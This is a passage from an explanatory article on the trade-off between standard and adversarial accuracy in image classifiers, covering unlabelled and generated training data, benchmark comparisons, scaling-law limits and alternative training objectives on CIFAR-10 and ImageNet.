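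Their explanation is that most of the robust error is boundary error, which comes from predictions that change under attack. An image with the wrong label can still teach a network to keep its prediction stable, so label errors add little to the boundary error.

Standard accuracy depends more on correct labels. When Uesato and colleagues used the same generated labels for standard training, each additional percentage point of label error lowered standard accuracy by about 0.8 points. They did not report how label errors affect the standard accuracy of the adversarially trained networks, but a network that learns mainly from another network's labels is likely to repeat that network's mistakes.

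The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Carmon and colleagues analysed the two Gaussian clouds that Schmidt and colleagues had used to show that robustness needs more data. The final classifier is the average of the unlabelled inputs, each multiplied by its generated label. If a third of the labels are wrong at random, they cancel half of the correct ones and leave a third of the signal. That signal still points in the right direction, and the noise averages out as the sample grows. Matching the quality achieved with correct labels takes nine times as many inputs, but the final classifier can become far more accurate than the one that generated the labels.

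Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. both prove that in this problem the extra data needed for robustness can all be unlabelled, up to a constant factor. In the previous section's 10,000-feature version, a classifier trained on one labelled example could label 99 more inputs almost perfectly, and training on all 100 would make it almost perfectly robust.

A photograph classifier's mistakes are systematic rather than random. If it mistakes a certain kind of dog for a cat, it does so in every such picture, and more pictures only repeat the error. Carmon and colleagues nevertheless used a network trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels to label the 500,000 unlabelled images, and their final network had higher robust accuracy than one adversarially trained on all 50,000 labels.

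### Images from the wrong distribution

Carmon and colleagues also studied the Gaussian problem when some of the unlabelled inputs are irrelevant, meaning that they contain no signal. If only a share $\alpha$ is relevant, the classifier needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant inputs as before, and so $1/\alpha^2$ times as many inputs in total. When half the inputs are irrelevant, it needs four times as many. On CIFAR-10, replacing half of the selected images with random ones still left a noticeable gain in robustness.

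Uesato and colleagues measured how much a milder distribution shift reduces robust accuracy. They trained on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 32,000 unlabelled ones. When the unlabelled images also came from the CIFAR-10 training set, robust accuracy reached 54.1%. When they were selected from the larger web collection, it reached 48.6%, still 16 points higher than without unlabelled images.

When training used all the CIFAR-10 labels, adding more web images eventually did harm. The following results are for networks of the same size under the strongest attack used.

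| Method | Unlabelled web images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | 87.1% | 47.1% |
| TRADES | none | 84.9% | 52.6% |
| Uesato and colleagues' method | 100,000 | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| Uesato and colleagues' method | 200,000 | 85.9% | 53.4% |
| Uesato and colleagues' method | 500,000 | 78.3% | 49.0% |

None of the networks trained with web images matched the standard accuracy of plain adversarial training, and adding 500,000 images lowered it by almost nine points. But Carmon and colleagues reached 89.7% with the same number of images from the same collection.

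The two teams chose their images differently. Uesato and colleagues kept pictures whose search terms matched a CIFAR-10 category and ranked them by the confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, which could not label a picture as belonging to none of the categories. They attribute the drop to unsuitable images among the 500,000. Their networks also fit the larger training sets poorly, with low robust accuracy even on the training images. A much deeper network trained with 200,000 web images raised robust accuracy to 56.3% and standard accuracy to 86.5%. Unlike the other team's, their training loss had no separate term for unaltered unlabelled images, the term that protects standard accuracy in the linear theory. No experiment varied these differences one at a time, so how much each contributed is unclear.

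## How much of the gap in image classifiers comes from limited data

Adding unlabelled photographs through robust self-training narrowed the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 but did not close it. This changed more than the sample size, because another network labelled the added photographs and many of them came from a somewhat different distribution. In 2019 Raghunathan and colleagues ran a simpler test that varied only the number of labelled CIFAR-10 photographs.

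### Smaller samples of CIFAR-10

Researchers trained a small wide residual network (the 40-2 model) on all 50,000 training images and on subsets as small as 1,250. At each size they compared standard training with adversarial training at perturbation sizes of 1/255, 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255. They averaged two runs per setting, or five for the smallest subset. After 200 passes through the data, every network classified all its unaltered training images correctly. In most cases the adversarially trained networks also classified more than 98% of their perturbed training images correctly, so incomplete training is unlikely to explain the differences.

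The gap shrank as the number of images grew, as it does on the staircase. Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolated the trend and concluded that the trade-off seen in practice is "indeed due to insufficient samples". The trend is good evidence that part of the gap at small sample sizes comes from the sample. The extrapolation to zero is much weaker, because a gap can also shrink towards a positive limit. To illustrate, take two invented curves for the gap at $n$ images, $10\,(1250/n)^{0.4}$ and $1+9\,(1250/n)^{0.527}$:

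| Training images | Gap that tends to 0 (points) | Gap that tends to 1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5,000 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 million | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Within the range of the experiment, the curves differ by at most about 0.4 points. That difference is too small to detect reliably with two runs per setting and a test set of 10,000 images, because the choice of test images alone can shift the measured difference between two networks by a few tenths of a point.

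The perturbations were also small. With all 50,000 images, a network of this type lost only 0.5 points at 1/255 and 1.9 points at 2/255, compared with the 7.9 points that a larger network lost at the usual 8/255. In Chen and colleagues' Gaussian problem, enough data closes the gap only when the perturbation is below a threshold. If photographs behave similarly, results up to 4/255 don't reliably predict results at 8/255.

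With 100 training images, the adversarially trained network was sometimes slightly more accurate than the standard one, whereas extending the trend down from 1,250 images would predict a large gap. Raghunathan and colleagues left such small samples out of their results because test accuracy was very low, and noted that the staircase does not reproduce this behaviour. Chen and colleagues also found a gap that first grows and then shrinks as the training set grows, in their Gaussian problem.

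### Cases without a loss

Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered test error on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a small convolutional network with perturbations of up to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The advantage over standard training was largest on small subsets of the training set and disappeared as both methods approached the same small error. With the full training set, robust accuracy was 91%.

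The drop in standard accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues reported on MNIST disappeared when Raghunathan and colleagues switched to Xavier initialisation, which scales a layer's random starting weights to its number of connections. The switch dramatically affected adversarial training, though it made no difference to standard training. An experimenter who chose the starting weights based on standard training would therefore not have noticed the problem, and could have mistaken an optimisation failure for a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

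MNIST is also an easy case for robustness. Most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding each pixel to the closer of the two undoes most perturbations of 0.3. MNIST therefore resembles the staircase without a slope, where invariance simplifies the function to be learned.

Training on rotated images doesn't lower standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 either. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues trained 40-2 networks on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about a tenth of the image size. They used either one random alteration per image or the worst of ten.

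| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy against rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Random alteration | 95.1% | 67.7% |
| Worst of ten alterations | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| Robust self-training, random | 95.8% | 70.9% |
| Robust self-training, worst of ten | 95.8% | 75.1% |

A gain of half a point is too small to matter much, but accuracy clearly does not fall the way it does with pixel perturbations. The networks in the last two rows also used 500,000 unlabelled images that the standard network did not have, so their further gain is weak evidence about the effect of robustness itself.

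Training against rotations and training against pixel perturbations use the same dataset of 50,000 images, so sample size alone cannot determine the gap. The gap also depends on how hard the invariance is to learn. A rotated picture may resemble others in the training set, because people take tilted and off-centre photographs, but the patterns that an attack adds rarely occur in photographs.

Adversarial pixel perturbations can even raise standard accuracy if the network processes the perturbed images separately. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called AdvProp for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. AdvProp changes batch normalisation, the step in which a network rescales its internal signals by their mean and variance over a batch of images. Adversarial images produce different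 means and variances from unaltered ones, so AdvProp gives them a second set of normalisation layers. The attack that creates the adversarial images during training also uses this second set (*Fast AdvProp*, 2022), but the network runs without it at test time (*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, 2021).

AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, by 0.7 points. It improved results by 4.8% to 7.0% on three test sets of corrupted, unusually difficult or restyled pictures, and bigger networks gained more. A still larger network reached 85.5% on ImageNet, beating a model that had about 9.4 times as many parameters and whose training included 3.5 billion Instagram images.

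AdvProp aims to improve standard accuracy, and the normalisation layers it keeps at test time were trained only on unaltered images, so it isn't an example of robustness without a loss of accuracy. But its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial images mislead a network about ordinary photographs. Adversarial images can evidently contain useful information that a network loses when it has to process both kinds of image in the same way. The benefit also depends on a lot of extra computation. *Fast AdvProp* reports that a version of AdvProp with only 15 passes through the data and a five-step attack performed much worse.

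### The gap in 186 published models

Papers on robust classifiers usually compare them with other robust classifiers, which makes the loss of standard accuracy hard to see. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the standard accuracy of each of 186 robust models with published results for a standardly trained network of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks.

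| Dataset and perturbation | Models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean gap (points) | Mean gap, exact matches only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

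The $\ell_2$ constraint limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change in each pixel value. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but divides its 50,000 training images among 100 categories.

The 17.5-point figure for CIFAR-100 is too high. Bunzel reports a standard accuracy of 75.13% and a gap of 20.21 points for the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. But that is the accuracy of the substitute network, a wide residual network called 40-8, on CIFAR-10. The comparable 28-10 network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average over exact matches, 14.0 points, avoids this mistake but covers only ten models.

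Averages over all years also hide progress. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the $\ell_\infty$ group have a mean standard accuracy of 93.65%, six points above the group's average. MixedNUTS has the highest standard accuracy in the group and comes within 0.11 points of its matched baseline by combining a robust classifier with a non-robust one. The collection includes no models from after 2024.

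Bunzel writes that matching the architecture isolates the effect of adversarial training, but the two networks would also need the same training data and equally good training procedures. In RobustBench, 26.5% of the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ models and 23.7% of the CIFAR-100 models used additional data, not counting models trained on synthetic images. Many of the baselines come from the original papers on each architecture, and for ImageNet Bunzel chose the original training recipes over improved ones. Both choices probably make the baselines too low and the gaps too small. In 94 of the 184 comparisons, the architectures match only approximately, which adds an error of unknown direction.

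CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images and the same perturbation size, but CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per category, and its gap is nearly twice as large in the exact matches. This is consistent with the gap coming from limited data. However, the categories in CIFAR-100 are also more alike, so a perturbation of the same size may more easily turn an image of one category into a plausible image of another.

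### Generated photographs

Most progress on CIFAR-10 since 2021 has come from training on artificial images made by diffusion models, networks that learn to turn random noise into a picture in small steps. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model than earlier teams had and otherwise kept almost the same training procedure. The table gives their results for a large wide residual network (the 70-16 model) with perturbations of 8/255, and the earlier results they list for the same architecture.

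| Generated images | Diffusion model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 million | older | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 million | older | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 1 million | newer | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| 5 million | newer | 92.6% | 67.9% |
| 50 million | newer | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Standard accuracy depended much more on the image generator than on the number of images. With the older generator, a hundred times as many images added only 0.2 points. A million images from the newer generator gave accuracy 3.2 points higher than 100 million from the older one.

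Better labels may be part of the reason. The older generator produced images without regard to category, so a classifier had to label them afterwards. Wang, Pang and colleagues generated images by category, so each image came with a label. For the runs with one million images, they generated five million and kept the 20% in each category that a network with standard training scored highest. The runs with more images also trained for longer, so the increase from 92.0% to 93.3% is not due to the number of images alone. A smaller network did slightly better with 20 million images and longer training than with 50 million images and shorter training.

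The generated images also removed robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while the fit to the training images keeps improving. Robust overfitting is a typical small-sample problem, so its removal supports limited data as an explanation.

The meaning of "limited data" is less obvious here. The diffusion model learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so any information its pictures contain about photographs comes from those images and the model's inductive bias. The original sample must therefore have contained enough information for a much more accurate robust classifier, and ordinary adversarial training failed to use it. Similarly, in the staircase example, the standard fit to five labelled anchors could guide robust training on the other stairs. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the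 diffusion model more directly, by training the classifier to align its internal representations with the diffusion model's. This improved adversarial training more than generated images alone did.

Generated images can help far more when the generator has learned from additional photographs. Tiny ImageNet is a set of 100,000 small training images in 200 categories, all taken from ImageNet. Without generated images, an adversarially trained network reached 51.6% standard accuracy and 21.6% robust accuracy. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on Tiny ImageNet raised these to 53.6% and 23.4%. With a generator trained on all of ImageNet, a million images raised them to 65.2% and 31.3%. The two runs also mixed real and generated images in different proportions, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than eleven points in standard accuracy.

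These comparisons include only adversarially trained networks, so they do not show how much a standardly trained network would gain from the same images. The 28-10 network reaches a standard accuracy of 92.4% at best. Standard training of this architecture on the original images gives 95.2% according to Raghunathan and colleagues and 96.0% according to Bunzel, so the gap would be 2.8 to 3.6 points. If generated images helped standard training as much as 500,000 web images did, the standard network would reach about 96.4% and the gap would be 4.0 points.

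Unequal training data can make the gap seem to disappear. In *VanillaBench*, the CIFAR-10 model that beats its matched baseline by the most has a standard accuracy of 95.74%, 0.40 points above the baseline. Wang, Pang and colleagues list that same accuracy for a 70-16 network trained with external images. The baseline is a smaller network trained without them.

### How far scaling might go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked what unlimited data and computing power would achieve. They adversarially trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. In nearly all of these runs the network saw each image only once. They then fitted a formula for the test loss, which can be written as

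$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\eta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. FID is a measure of how far the generated images differ statistically from real ones, and it is zero for a perfect generator. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term is the loss from a network that is too small and the second the loss from too few images. The last remains however large both become, and it grows as the generated images become less realistic.

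With a good image generator, the best way to use more compute is to increase network size and the amount of data at roughly the same rate. Both limit these networks, so increasing only one soon stops helping. Bartoldson and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 74% with 300 million generated images.

Their formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with a perfect generator. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Training their best model took about $10^{21}$. The prediction therefore extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude in computation, which makes it even less secure than the extrapolation from 50,000 CIFAR-10 images to infinite data. The formula predicts a loss that combines performance on unaltered and perturbed images, so it doesn't predict standard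 accuracy separately.

To find out why robust accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the perturbed images that fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people would correctly label about 90% of all perturbed test images. The attack changed the other 10% so much that their original labels no longer fit. For example, people no longer agreed that one image of a horse showed a horse. If people correctly label every image that the network gets right, nearly two in five of the network's errors on perturbed images are on images whose original labels no longer fit.

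Perturbations of size 8/255 sometimes change the class a person sees in an image, although researchers commonly describe them as imperceptible. Adversarial training therefore requires the network to label some images "horse" when a person would see something else, and more data cannot remove that conflict.

By the earlier argument from human accuracy, an estimate of 90% means that the most robust classifier has a standard accuracy of at least 90%. The best standard classifiers are close to 100% on CIFAR-10, so the conflict could lower standard accuracy by at most about ten points. That limit is too loose to rule out the conflict as a major cause of the 7.9 points lost in the 2019 comparison. However, the adversarially trained network in that comparison reached only 87.3%, which is 2.7 points below the minimum for the most robust classifier. The ten-point limit is also somewhat uncertain,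 because the attack searched for alterations that fool a network. An attack designed to fool people would probably lower the 90% estimate and so allow a larger conflict.

Attacks that change an image's correct label probably matter more for recent networks than for early ones. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that people are more easily fooled by images made to attack a robust network than by images made to attack an ordinary one. Changes that mean nothing to a person can fool a weakly robust network, but as networks become more robust, successful attacks have to alter what the picture appears to show.

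### Changing the training method instead of the data

A different training objective can recover some standard accuracy from the same images. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that a network classifies correctly but that lie so close to its decision boundary that an attack a tenth of the usual size changes the prediction. When they reduced the perturbations for these images to that tenth, or removed them, the network's robust accuracy hardly changed, and with a suitable choice its standard accuracy rose. Weakening the perturbations for all the other images made the network much less robust.

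They attribute the trade-off partly to these boundary images. In their view, full-strength perturbations of such images contain few patterns that carry over to new images, so fitting them only complicates the decision boundary. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses smaller perturbations near the boundary and adds a penalty that encourages predictions to change smoothly between attacked versions of the same image. The following results are averages of three runs on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a fairly small network. MART gives extra weight to misclassified images, and Cons-AT requires similar predictions for attacked versions of two augmented copies of an image.

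| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 82.9% | 46.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| MART | 77.9% | 46.7% |
| Cons-AT | 83.4% | 47.7% |
| RAAT | 83.7% | 47.9% |

RAAT gains 0.8 points of standard accuracy over ordinary adversarial training. With the larger 28-10 network the gain is 0.05 points, well within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100 it gains 2.0 points with the small network and nothing with the larger one. These gains are small compared with the gaps in *VanillaBench*.

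The older methods in the table are more informative about the cause of the gap. MART and ordinary adversarial training have the same robust accuracy, but their standard accuracies differ by five points, even with the same images and architecture. A large part of a measured gap can therefore depend on the choice of objective. Earlier work had similar results with attacks that grow stronger during training or stop just after crossing the decision boundary. According to the survey by Bai and colleagues, such methods improve standard accuracy while preserving robustness.

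The choice of which weights to train also affects accuracy. Wang, Ding and Wang adversarially trained a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10. Updating only the 3.1 million weights most sensitive to adversarial images gave 3.0 points more standard accuracy and 2.8 points more robust accuracy than LoRA, a common method that instead trains 4.7 million added weights. Since LoRA had more trainable weights, a shortage of them cannot explain its lower accuracy. A better inductive bias is a more likely reason for the difference, although with another network, Swin-B, standard accuracy was about the same for both methods.

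### Limited data and its rivals

The comparison over time gives the firmest estimate of how much of the original loss was avoidable. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues reported a standard accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% for an adversarially trained 28-10 network. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 92.4% and 67.3% with the same basic architecture, against a stronger attack. Since the later network is better on both measures, the earlier one could have been as robust as it was without losing about five of the 7.9 points of standard accuracy. Neither a conflict between the two goals nor a network that is too small can explain those five points.

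Better optimisation alone probably doesn't explain the increase either. Wang, Pang and colleagues list five networks from 2020 and 2021 that were at least as deep and used no generated images. Despite improved training methods, their standard accuracies were between 84.5% and 86.4%. The large increase came with generated images, especially better ones.

The causes of the remaining three or four points are harder to identify. Network capacity accounts for some of them. When Wang, Pang and colleagues moved from the 28-10 to the 70-16 network, keeping the same million generated images and training schedule, standard accuracy rose by 0.9 points and robust accuracy by 2.2. The rest could come from changed labels, whose share may grow as robust accuracy approaches 90%, or from a shortage of real photographs, since the generator learned from only 50,000 and its images are not perfect substitutes.

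Poor optimisation is also harder to rule out as a cause of the gap in these newer networks than in the early ones. On the original CIFAR-10 images, perfect accuracy on the perturbed training set was a sign that training had succeeded. This check doesn't work for a network trained on tens of millions of images only once or twice, where a poor fit could come from too few parameters, too little training or perturbed images that no longer match their labels.

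A cleaner test would train standard and adversarial networks on the same increasingly large sets of real, correctly labelled photographs, with perturbations of up to 8/255. CIFAR-10 is too small for this, but SVHN is large enough. Carmon and colleagues have already trained a robust network at 4/255 on about 604,000 labelled house numbers from SVHN. The comparison still needs a standard network trained on the same images.
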